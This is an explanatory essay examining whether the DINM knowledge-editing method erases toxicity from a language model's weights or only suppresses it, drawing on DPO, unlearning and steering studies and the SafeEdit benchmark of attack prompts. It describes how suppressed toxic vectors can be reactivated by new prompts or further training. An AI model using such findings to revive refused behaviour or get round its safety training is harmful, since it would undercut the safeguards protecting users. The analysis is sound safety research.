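# DINM and the claim that editing a language model erases toxicity instead of suppressing it

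## What is the difference between erasing toxicity and suppressing it?

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) makes a large language model refuse harmful requests by editing one of its layers with a single example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, presented at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They hypothesize that two common ways of making a model safer, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), "may merely suppress the activations of toxic parameters", while DINM lowers the toxicity of the parameters themselves "to a certain extent". If they are right, the difference matters a lot in practice, because toxic parameters that remain in a model can become active again when somebody finds the right prompt.

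### How a layer writes to the hidden state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that at first represents only that token. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes the result. The layer adds its output to the hidden state. The prediction therefore depends on the sum of the initial representation and every layer's output.

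The MLP block consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function, σ, between them. The first matrix compares the hidden state x with a set of key vectors k, which gives one activation m per key. The second is the value matrix. It holds one value vector v for each activation, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

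The activations depend on the prompt, but the value vectors are fixed weights. Each value vector raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, and some have a recognisable theme. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found one that mostly promotes obscenities. It is in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers and 4,096 value vectors per layer.

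SFT trains a model further on prompts paired with good answers, which raises the probability of those answers. DPO trains on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the other. Both changes are measured relative to a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages large departures from it. Either method can adjust weights throughout the model. Knowledge editing changes a small, chosen set of weights after training, usually to correct a fact, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. DINM is a knowledge editing method that edits only the value matrix of one layer.

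### A toy case

Suppose an MLP block has two value vectors, and some direction in the hidden state represents toxicity. The first vector has a component of 0.5 in that direction and the second has a component of 0.2. A harmful prompt gives the vectors activations of 2 and 1, so the block adds 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 units of toxicity to the hidden state.

Suppression lowers an activation without changing the value vector. If training cuts the first activation from 2 to 0.5, the toxic output drops to 0.45. Erasure lowers the toxic component of the vector itself. If an edit cuts the first toxic component from 0.5 to 0.1 and the activations don't change, the output drops to 0.4. Now suppose a new prompt pushes the first activation back up to 2.

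| Model | First activation | First toxic component | Toxic output | Output after the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Suppressed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Erased | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two repaired models are almost indistinguishable on the old prompt, so a drop in toxic output doesn't show whether the toxicity was erased or suppressed. The erasure is also partial in this example, since the erased vector still has a toxic component of 0.1. An activation of 10 would bring the output back to 1.2.

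Erasing toxicity and suppressing it both change a model's weights. Suppression changes activations, which depend on the weights in earlier layers and in the key vectors, so it has to change weights somewhere. Only erasure changes the weights that write the toxic content.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, produced suppression in a network only slightly larger than this example. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature while they held the compressing half fixed, and the output for that feature fell almost to zero. They then restored one number, the bias that helps set the threshold for that output. Across 100 such networks, the average score for distinguishing inputs with the feature from inputs without it rose from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815, where 1 is perfect.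 Much of the information about the feature had remained in the network, but the threshold had kept it out of the output.

The same experiments give reason for caution when treating a revived behaviour as evidence of suppression. Another intervention also raised the silent output, but the output was then higher for inputs without the feature than for inputs with it. And when Samanta and colleagues let the compressing half train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias had no effect (0.501), because the internal signal had weakened. Whether a network hides a feature or loses much of it can therefore depend on how the network is trained.

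### What DPO left in place

The suggestion that DPO suppresses toxicity rather than erasing it comes from a January 2024 study of GPT-2 medium by Lee and colleagues. Toxicity there means insulting or obscene language. To find the weights behind it, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's final hidden states to label comments as toxic or non-toxic. It correctly labeled 94% of the comments held back from training. The probe is in effect a direction in the hidden state, like the one in the toy case, and they selected the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with it.

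They checked that these vectors mattered by giving the model 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text and scoring its continuations with an automated toxicity detector. The average score was 0.453, and subtracting just one of the toxic vectors from the final hidden state lowered it to 0.305.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations. The preferred one in each pair was the model's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the other was a continuation they had steered towards toxicity using the probe. Training cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

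The activation of those vectors had fallen. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state, which moved it away from the inputs that trigger the toxic vectors. The value vectors in the earlier layers had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the shift they caused. Most units in an MLP block are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive unit has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a small change by a small negative number reverses its direction, and thousands of these reversed changes made up the shift.

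If the toxic vectors were still intact, it should be possible to reactivate them. Lee and colleagues amplified the response of seven of them, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its starting value. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as before, so the amplification had not simply broken it. The version of their paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that July added Llama 2 7B, a larger model whose MLP blocks have gates that can switch value vectors off. DPO had reduced its toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, and reactivating the toxic vectors only partly reversed this, raising the score to 0.217 or 0.244 depending on the technique.

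This is good evidence that DPO left the toxic vectors in the model. It is weaker evidence that DPO works by suppressing them, because a vector's ability to produce toxic text does not show how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity came from suppressing it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later attributed 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons, depending on the model.

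Lee and colleagues ended with a question for future work: "can we eliminate undesirable regions, as opposed to bypassing them?" They also wondered what would happen if training updated only the weights that elicit the unwanted output. Wang and colleagues take up that question with DINM and credit the earlier paper for it, but they use two of its central terms differently. In their experiments, toxicity mainly means compliance with a harmful request, such as a question about where to sell stolen art, and a model can comply without using rude language. Lee's paper uses "toxic region" for the set of hidden states that trigger a toxic vector, whereas the DINM paper uses it for a block of weights, the entire value matrix of the chosen layer. Wang and colleagues note this difference in an appendix. It matters because changing key vectors so that nothing triggers the toxic values could eliminate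 a region in Lee's sense, but in the toy case this would still count as suppression.

### Three tests of erasure

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data or facts, draws the same distinction. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods that aim to remove information from those that aim only to suppress it, and treats full, irreversible removal as hard to guarantee. Most of the relevant experiments concern facts, so they apply to toxicity only by analogy. Still, they make it fairly clear that anyone claiming erasure should show that the responsible weights changed, that this change causes the safer behaviour, and that the behaviour survives new prompts and further training.

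**The responsible weights changed.** A change in the weights is easy to find, but by itself it is weak evidence of erasure. In the toy case, training could leave both value vectors unchanged and bring a third into use, with a toxic component of −0.8 and an activation of 1. The output would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, as it does under erasure, but it would return to 1.2 on any prompt that didn't activate the third vector.

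Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found this pattern when they made a three-billion-parameter model forget facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's influence on a fact by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the fact's probability changes as the activation changes. With the usual unlearning methods, including DPO, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. Training had mostly added inhibitors, and the neurons that carried the fact kept much of their strength. Evidence of erasure therefore has to show a loss in the weights that produce the behaviour, not just that the model has changed overall.

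**That change causes the safer behaviour.** An edit may reduce the toxic component of a matrix and make the model refuse more often without the first causing the second. Researchers test for a causal link by patching, in which they copy activations or weights from one version of a model into another and see how the output changes. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses patching on two models of about seven billion parameters, restoring activations and weights piece by piece after unlearning to find out which restorations bring the lost knowledge back.

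*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) measures how far unlearning has removed knowledge from each layer of a model. It inserts hidden states from a reference model that lacks the knowledge into the original model, layer by layer, and records how much the original's predictions worsen. It then does the same with hidden states from the unlearned model. If the predictions worsen equally in both cases, the knowledge is gone from that layer. If the unlearned model's hidden states don't worsen them at all, the knowledge is still there in a form the original model can use.

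If a method edits a single matrix, patching the original matrix back in restores all the model's original weights, so the old behaviour must return. The result would be the same whether the edit had weakened a toxic vector or trained the matrix to produce a refusal that overrides it. A useful test would separate the toxic part of the change from the rest and reverse only that part.

**The behaviour survives new prompts and further training.** New prompts correspond to the last column in the toy table. Further training is usually a harsher test because it can alter whatever was suppressing the behaviour. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of mutually independent facts from a model, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. The other facts couldn't be inferred from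 the retraining set, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. For facts learned during the model's initial training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, across the methods they tried.

Harmless training can have a similar effect. After training on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, Yang and colleagues' models went from answering none of the forgotten questions to answering between 13% and 64% of them, depending on the model and the method. One possible reason is that the original edit changed the weights only slightly. According to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks trained on logical formulas, erasure often leaves weights close to their old values. Retraining on unrelated material then moved them partly back toward those values, more consistently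 than random drift would explain.

The retraining test is harder to interpret for toxicity, because willingness to answer harmful requests is a general behavior, and training on harmful answers could teach it to a model that never had it. Further training on harmless data is a better test, because if toxicity returns, it is hard to attribute to the new data.

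## How does DINM choose and edit a layer, and what did it achieve?

To edit a model, DINM needs a harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, a benchmark of such cases that supplies both the examples for the edits and the prompts for testing them.

### The SafeEdit benchmark

SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which make a model more likely to answer a harmful question, for example by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues collected unsafe answers by giving the combined prompts to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and safe answers by giving GPT-4 the questions without the attack prompts. The test set has 1,350 cases.

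An automated classifier decides whether each answer is safe. The researchers made it by training RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on answers labeled by people. It is about 97% accurate, so differences of a percentage point or two between methods mean little.

Each test case gets its own edit. The researchers edit the original model with one case, test the result, and then go back to the original model for the next case. Defense success (DS) is the share of cases in which the edited model responds safely to the same prompt that they used for the edit. That is a low bar, because the edit trained the model on a safe answer to exactly that prompt. Defense generalization (DG) is more informative. It has four versions, each with a different input:

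- the same question without an attack prompt
- the same question with a new attack prompt
- a new question with the same attack prompt
- a new question with a new attack prompt

Average DG is the mean of these four scores. Only the last test uses both a question and an attack prompt that differ from those used in the edit.

### From one example to an edited layer

Methods for editing facts usually use the subject of a sentence, such as the person a fact is about, to locate where to edit. Harmful prompts often have no clear subject, and an answer is harmful because of its overall meaning rather than any particular word. DINM therefore compares two whole answers.

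It runs the model on the harmful prompt X with the safe answer, and again with the unsafe answer. At each layer ℓ it measures how far apart the two hidden states h are, and it selects the layer with the largest distance:

ℓ* = argmax_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

The double bars stand for the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues call the selected layer the toxic layer.

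DINM then freezes every weight in the model except that layer's value matrix, and trains the matrix for 10 gradient steps. The main part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L_edit = −log P(Y_safe | X)

which falls as the safe answer Y_safe becomes more probable. A second part protects the model's other abilities. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the edited model's predictions on an ordinary question and answer move away from the original model's. In one SafeEdit case the ordinary request is for an apology email to a customer whose order is late.

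The MLP block's output at a token is m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to the value vector vᵢ is mᵢg, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the vector to vᵢ − ηmᵢg. The vectors that the example activates most strongly change the most, in whatever direction makes the safe answer more likely and keeps the KL penalty small. Neither part of the loss measures toxicity in the matrix, so the loss doesn't distinguish between weakening a toxic vector and promoting a refusal.

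DINM uses a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral AI. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that DINM's results depend strongly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

The last part of DINM appends a suffix to every query with an instruction to keep the answer safe, rather than editing the model.

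### Results against other editing methods

DINM raised average DG from 43.51 to 86.74 on LLaMA2 and from 47.30 to 96.84 on Mistral. On both models, this was the highest average among the four methods Wang and colleagues compared. Of the other three, FT-L fine-tunes the MLP block of a single layer, which its designers chose by tracing where models process facts. MEND trains a small auxiliary network to turn a gradient into an edit. Ext-Sub uses a deliberately bad model to work out what to subtract from the original model's weights.

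Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, list the same averages for DINM and the original LLaMA2, along with the separate scores and those of FT-L:

| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | DS | Same question, no attack | Same question, new attack | New question, same attack | New question, new attack | Average DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.44 | 84.30 | 22.00 | 46.59 | 21.15 | 43.51 |
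| FT-L | 97.70 | 89.67 | 47.48 | 96.53 | 38.81 | 68.12 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 95.58 | 77.28 | 96.55 | 77.54 | 86.74 |

The FT-L average here is the mean of its four DG scores. Lu and colleagues give 74.04, which is the mean of those four scores and the DS score.

FT-L and DINM perform about equally well when the attack prompt stays the same, even on a new question. Most of DINM's advantage comes from new attack prompts, where it scores about 77 and FT-L scores 47 or 39. This improvement matters because an edit that works only against the attack prompt used to make it would be of little use.

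The edit also lowered LLaMA2's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 55.15 to 53.37, and its summarization score, based on word overlap with a reference summary, from 22.29 to 20.22. FT-L barely changed either number. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of knowledge editing on general abilities as "relatively minor", but they measured these drops after only one edit, while the safety scores average over 1,350. In another of their experiments, the drops varied with the example used for the edit. These two tasks also don't directly test whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, a problem that later studies found.

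### Separating the suffix from the edit

The suffix changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone, so any safety it adds is not erasure. Wang and colleagues measured how well the suffix and the edit work separately. Rounded to one decimal place, the average DG scores are:

| | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5 | 47.3 |
| Suffix only | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| Edit only | 77.7 | 75.7 |
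| Suffix and edit | 86.7 | 96.8 |

On LLaMA2, the suffix alone adds 21.8 points (65.3 − 43.5) and the edit alone adds 34.2 (77.7 − 43.5). Together they add 43.2 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, 56.0, which would have brought the score to 99.5. On Mistral, the separate gains are 27.0 and 28.4, and their sum would raise the score to an impossible 102.7.

The edit's contribution therefore depends on whether the suffix is already present. The edit adds 34.2 points to LLaMA2 without the suffix and 21.4 with it. For Mistral, it adds 28.4 and 22.5. Averaged over the two starting points, the edit accounts for just under two-thirds of DINM's gain on LLaMA2 and about half on Mistral. Without the suffix, DINM's lead over FT-L on LLaMA2 falls from 18.6 points to 9.6.

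Counting unsafe answers shows more clearly how the two parts interact. The original LLaMA2 gives unsafe answers 56.5% of the time. The suffix alone leaves 61% of those and the edit alone leaves 39%, so if they worked independently, using both would leave 13.7% of all answers unsafe. The measured rate is 13.3%. The same calculation for Mistral predicts 11.9%, but the measured rate is only 3.2%. On Mistral the two parts seem to reinforce each other, perhaps because the edit makes the model more responsive to the suffix.

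On the hardest test, which uses a new question and a new attack prompt, the suffix alone outperforms the edit alone, scoring 55.33 to 52.17 on LLaMA2 and 74.81 to 60.60 on Mistral. The edit has the higher averages only because the other three tests reuse the question or the attack prompt from the edit.

### Does the distance measure find toxicity?

Mistral and LLaMA2 each have 32 layers. On Mistral, DINM chose layer 32 in all 1,350 cases. On LLaMA2, it chose layer 29 in 1,147 cases, layer 30 in 182 and layer 32 in 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that different harmful prompts trigger toxicity in the same place, which would explain why an edit based on one prompt protects against others. As support, they point out that DINM both chose layers more consistently and generalized better on Mistral. But this compares only two models, and DINM might keep choosing the same layer for a more mundane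 reason.

The L2 distance between two hidden states depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. If both have length r and the angle is θ, the distance is 2r sin(θ/2). Suppose the states for the safe and unsafe answers have length 10 at a middle layer, with an angle of 60° between them. Their distance is 10. If they have length 40 at the last layer and the angle is only 20°, their distance is about 13.9. DINM would choose the last layer because the distance is larger, even though the states are much closer in direction there.

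Hidden states tend to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why with a simple model. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L, so the typical length is about √L. A later layer has to add a vector of about that length to have much influence, which makes the growth even faster. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites measurements by Heimersheim and Turner in which the length grew exponentially across the layers of several models.

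The amount of growth varies. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analyzed in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *LayerRoPE* (2026) says that growth of several orders of magnitude between a model's input and its final layers is common. In Mistral models, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the hidden states of certain tokens with extremely large values keep growing after the early layers. These findings make it quite plausible that an unnormalized distance favours late layers, though none of these studies tested DINM.

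LLaMA2 doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. If the distance just followed the size of the hidden states, and that size grew through the last layer, DINM would always choose layer 32, but it rarely did. A finding by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* may explain why. They found that a few numbers in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B are thousands of times larger than the median. These numbers occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. If DINM compared such a token in one answer with an ordinary token in the other, these numbers could dominate the distance up to layer 30. This is conjecture, and it depends on which tokens DINM compares.

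As a control, the location step could compare two different harmless answers to a harmless question. If it still chose layer 32 on Mistral, the choice would not be specific to toxicity. Dividing each distance in the original comparison by the size of the hidden states would show how much of the result comes from scale.

Wang and colleagues tested the location step by leaving it out. The average score fell from 96.55 to 67.88 on Mistral and from 88.59 to 80.26 on LLaMA2. (These averages include DS as well as the four DG scores.) But the Mistral result "without location" is identical to their result for editing layer 1, and layer 1 was the worst of the layers they tried:

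| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Average score, including DS |
|---|---|
| Suffix only, no edit | 71.64 |
| Edit at layer 1 | 67.88 |
| Edit at layer 15 | 76.73 |
| Edit at layer 31 | 77.57 |
| Edit at layer 32 | 96.55 |

The choice of layer clearly matters on Mistral. Editing layer 1 was worse than not editing the model. Layer 31 is a fairer comparison, and editing layer 32 still scored 19 points higher.

Layer 32's large advantage doesn't show that toxicity is stored there. No layers come after it, so training can use its value matrix to raise the probability of a refusal directly, while later layers can weaken or redirect an edit made anywhere else. The learning rate may also matter, because a rate that works well at layer 32 could be too low or too high for layer 15. Either explanation would account for the advantage even if toxicity were spread evenly through the model.

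There is also evidence that editing a middle layer can work. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer of three models to separate harmful prompts in SafeEdit from harmless ones. The classifiers did best at layers 10 to 15 and slightly worse at earlier and later layers. Their method, ToxEdit, trains a copy of the value matrix at the best layer and uses the copy only when the classifier flags a prompt as harmful. Its average DG was about 98 on all three models.

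In one experiment, Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every prompt through the edited matrix, which makes their method much more like DINM. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, average DG was 99.29, against 99.40 for DINM, although both edits badly damaged the model's answers to ordinary requests. At least on that model, a middle layer seems to be as good a place to train refusals as the one DINM picks. Lu and colleagues locate a layer by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, while DINM compares safe and unsafe answers. A model might detect a harmful request in its middle layers and produce the harmful answer in later ones.

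Research on toxic language hasn't found a single location either. *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* found toxic memories in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, whereas the vector of obscenities that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium is in layer 19 of 24. These models are older and smaller, and toxicity in these studies means offensive language.

Even a good method of locating information may not identify the best layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, which uses patching to find where a model stores a fact. The tracing results did not show which MLP layer to edit to replace the fact, although the choice of layer strongly affected how well the edit worked. Likewise, layer 32 could be the best place to edit Mistral even if its toxicity is not stored there.

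## Did the paper's measurements show erasure?

The evidence for erasure comes from an analysis that Wang and colleagues ran only on Mistral. They compared the original model with versions trained with SFT, DPO and DINM at layer 32, the layer DINM edits. The results are compatible with a small amount of erasure, but also with an edit that taught the model to refuse and left most of its toxicity in place.

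### The two measurements

The first measurement scores the toxicity of the value matrix. Following Lee and colleagues, the researchers trained a toxicity probe on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of online comments. They then compared the probe's direction p with each value vector v in the matrix and took the average cosine similarity:

toxicity score = (1/n) Σ cos(vᵢ, p)

Each layer of Mistral has n = 14,336 value vectors. The second measurement compares the activations entering the matrix with those of the original model, over 1,350 inputs.

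| Change from the original Mistral | Activations | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Clear shift | Almost none |
| DPO | Clear shift | Almost none |
| DINM | Zero | Down 2.72% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in mechanism, with SFT and DPO steering information around the toxic region and DINM making the region itself less toxic. They introduce this conclusion with "we speculate", call the mechanism hypothetical, and, on their project page, describe the work as a "preliminary mechanistic analysis".

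Later descriptions of the result are less cautious. The project page drops the "may" from the paper's statement that toxic regions "may still remain" after SFT and DPO. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, says the DINM analysis "demonstrates" the difference.

### Why DINM's activations could not shift

The zero in the table follows from DINM's design. The edit changes only the value matrix, which a layer applies after computing its activations, so the same input must produce the same activations before and after the edit. An edit to the same matrix that made the model give harmful answers would also have scored zero.

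The activations did shift under SFT and DPO, but this is weak evidence of a bypass. Both methods can change the layers before layer 32, and almost any training that changes those layers will move the activations at layer 32. Training Mistral to write in a different style would probably move them too. To show that the shift makes the model safer, the researchers would have needed to copy the shifted activations into the original model and see whether it started refusing.

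The result might also differ on LLaMA2, where DINM usually chose layer 29 or 30. Editing layer 29 changes the hidden state passed to layers 30 to 32, and so changes their activations. On that model, DINM could be steering information around toxic vectors in the later layers, which is the mechanism Wang and colleagues attribute to SFT and DPO.

### What the 2.72% drop could mean

The drop in the toxicity score is the only direct evidence of erasure, but the score is a poor measure of the behavior in question. The probe was trained to recognize abusive comments, while SafeEdit tests compliance with harmful requests, which can be polite. An edit that promotes apologetic refusals might lower the score only because apologies don't resemble insults.

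An average over 14,336 vectors also doesn't show how much each one changed. Suppose the average similarity was 0.01 before the edit. A 2.72% drop is then an average of 0.000272 per vector, or about 3.9 when summed over the matrix. That total could come from 39 vectors each losing 0.1, a large change that might matter a great deal. It could just as easily come from every vector losing 0.000272, which looks more like a slight tilt of the whole matrix than the removal of anything.

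The average is even harder to interpret because similarities can be positive or negative. In their study of how DPO reduces toxicity, Yang and colleagues trained a similar probe on Mistral-7B. Among the neurons whose toxic contribution fell under DPO (a neuron is one activation together with its value vector), about half pointed towards the probe and half away from it. If layer 32 is similar, positive and negative similarities mostly cancel, leaving an average so close to zero that a tiny absolute change can be a noticeable percentage.

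About half of Mistral's neurons also have negative activations on average, which reverses the effect of their value vectors. For example, a vector with a toxic component of 0.3 and an activation of −1 contributes −0.3 to the toxic output, so it reduces toxicity. If an edit cuts its toxic component to 0.1, the contribution becomes −0.1 and the toxic output rises by 0.2, even though the average toxicity of the matrix has fallen. A better score would multiply each vector's toxic component by its activation on harmful prompts and add up the products.

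It is also unclear whether one direction can represent toxicity. Yang and colleagues extracted three toxic directions from GPT-2 medium, corresponding roughly to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. A matrix could therefore become less toxic when measured along one direction and more toxic along another.

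The comparison with SFT and DPO is also flawed because DINM can change only the matrix that Wang and colleagues scored, whereas SFT and DPO can spread their changes over the whole model. DINM would probably move that matrix's score more whether it erased toxicity or suppressed it. A useful control would be an edit of the same size that teaches something harmless, such as answering in French. If that also moved the score by two or three percent, the 2.72% change would be very weak evidence of erasure.

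Even a perfectly measured drop wouldn't show whether it caused the refusals. If every vector in the toy case lost 2.72% of its toxic component, the toxic output would fall only from 1.2 to 1.17. On Mistral, though, the edit without the suffix cut the share of unsafe answers by more than half. The drop could still have caused the refusals, since a small change can be enough to make a model refuse instead of comply, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Lee and colleagues had at least subtracted toxic vectors and reactivated them to see how the output changed.

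A direct test would be fairly easy. If p has length 1, the change in each value vector splits into two parts:

Δvᵢ = (Δvᵢ · p) p + the rest

Researchers could split the edit's effect into the change in toxicity that the probe measures and everything else, then apply each part to the original model separately. If the change in measured toxicity produced the refusals on its own, the case for erasure would be much stronger. If the other part produced them, the 2.72% drop in measured toxicity would be a side effect.

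### The edit as an offset

There is another way to describe what DINM does, and it makes the edit look much more like steering. Write the activations as a row of numbers m, the value matrix as W and the edit as ΔW. After the edit, the MLP block's output is

m(W + ΔW) = mW + mΔW

The first term is exactly what the original block would have produced, including anything toxic. The second is an offset that depends on the input. So for any given input, editing the matrix has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and adding that offset to its output.

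The form of the offset follows from how DINM trains. One step of plain gradient descent on one token changes each value vector by −η times its activation times the gradient g. If the example's activations are m₀, the offset on a new prompt with activations m is

mΔW = −η (m · m₀) g

The push is always in the direction −g, which makes the safe answer more likely, and its size depends on how closely the new prompt's activations match those of the example. The real edit adds up many such terms, one for each token of the answer at each of 10 steps, along with terms from the KL penalty, and the optimizer may rescale them. Still, this simple version offers a plausible explanation for why one example can protect against many others, because harmful prompts that produce similar activations all receive a similar push towards refusal. This explanation doesn't depend on the example having revealed where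 toxicity is stored.

On Mistral, the push comes just before the model predicts the next word. Ignoring a normalization step, −g at that point is the output vector of the safe token minus the average output vector of the tokens the model was already predicting. The edit therefore makes words like those in the safe answer more likely and the alternatives less likely. It doesn't change layers 1 to 31, so for the same text their hidden states are identical before and after the edit. Any information those layers computed about how to answer a harmful request is still there.

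In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) derive a very similar expression for DPO. A DPO step pushes the final hidden state towards the output vector of the preferred token and away from that of the rejected one. They trained a 7B Llama model with DPO on general preference data and measured how its final hidden state shifted on new prompts. The shifts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities to the average shift in the high 0.9s. Subtracting the average shift almost restored the original model's behavior.

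This fits the view that DPO leaves the underlying model largely intact, though Raina and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO teaches models to behave without teaching them to believe. A model's predictions depend only on its final hidden state, so undoing each prompt's own shift would restore the original predictions by definition. The result is informative because one shared shift works for nearly all prompts. Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for DINM. It would be worth making, because if DINM's offsets were also nearly parallel, it would be hard to maintain that the two methods work in fundamentally different ways.

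Six of DINM's ten authors, including Mengru Wang, later co-wrote *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which adopts the general form of this argument. It treats weight updates as the same kind of operation as activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states while it runs. In the paper's framework, both methods add a change to a layer's output. With a weight update, the change depends on the layer's input, while a steering vector adds the same change every time.

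In their experiments on weight updates, Xu and colleagues trained only the value matrix of one layer, as DINM does. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, this raised accuracy on a test of psychopathic personality tendencies from 50% to 100%, and a trained steering vector raised it to 97%. As they increased the strength of either intervention, the model's preference for the target behavior rose almost linearly and then leveled off, while its ability to produce coherent, relevant text declined. They used middle layers and say they left safety-critical content largely unexplored, so their results don't show that DINM works by steering. But the results do make it harder to treat a change in the value matrix as a different kind of mechanism from a change in activations.

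A good objection to this argument is that the split into mW and mΔW is only notation. The edited model stores only the sum W + ΔW, so no prompt can reach the original W. If ΔW cancels the toxic part of each value vector, then adding the offset is erasure. In the toy case, cutting the first toxic component from 0.5 to 0.1 is the same as adding an offset of −0.8 when the activation is 2. The offset grows in proportion to the activation, so it cancels the same share of that vector's toxicity however strongly a prompt triggers it.

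The algebra is therefore consistent with erasure, but a changed value matrix and a safer output are not enough to establish it. Erasure depends on which vectors changed and in what direction. DINM's training gives some reason to doubt that ΔW cancels toxicity in general. If a toxic vector has zero activation on both the harmful example and the ordinary one used for the KL penalty, it receives no gradient and does not change. A new prompt that activates that vector will still get the vector's full toxic output.

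In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) identify another limit. They derive the same extra term for edits to the value matrix and show that steering after the MLP block can account for it, while steering before the block cannot. But an edit to the value matrix can change only what the MLP block adds to the incoming hidden state, whereas steering after the whole layer can change both the block's output and the incoming state. In Mistral's last layer, the incoming state holds everything that the earlier layers added, which DINM can outweigh but not remove.

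### Is a permanent change an erasure?

Wang and colleagues could reply that DINM still differs from steering because it makes "permanent adjustments". The edit is part of the weights, so it applies to every prompt without anyone intervening while the model runs. This is a practical advantage over methods that adjust each output during generation, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* draws this contrast.

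Permanence doesn't separate DINM from SFT and DPO, which also change the weights permanently. It is also weak evidence of erasure. As Xu and colleagues point out, a steering vector is equivalent to a change in a layer's bias, a fixed set of numbers added to its output. An engineer could save that bias with the model, making the change permanent without erasing anything. And DINM as published still needs the safety suffix on every query at run time.

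### Does leftover toxicity explain poor generalization?

If SFT and DPO leave toxic regions in place, new prompts should be able to trigger them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why such methods generalize poorly to unfamiliar malicious inputs, but their own comparison gives this little support. They built a separate test set, SafeEdit-test-ALL, to compare DINM fairly with conventional training. On Mistral, with new questions and new attack prompts, DPO scored 91.85 and DINM 94.48. This gap of 2.63 points is small given the safety classifier's error rate, and one would certainly expect a larger gap if DPO had left a toxic region exposed and DINM had removed it.

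DPO training cut Mistral's question-answering score from 51.24 to 6.12. A model that damaged may give safe answers because it can no longer give useful ones, so DPO's safety score of 91.85 doesn't show that it can generalize well and keep the model working. DINM matched that score with a single example and far less damage, which is a real achievement. But DPO produced too few failures for its result to be evidence that leftover toxicity causes them.

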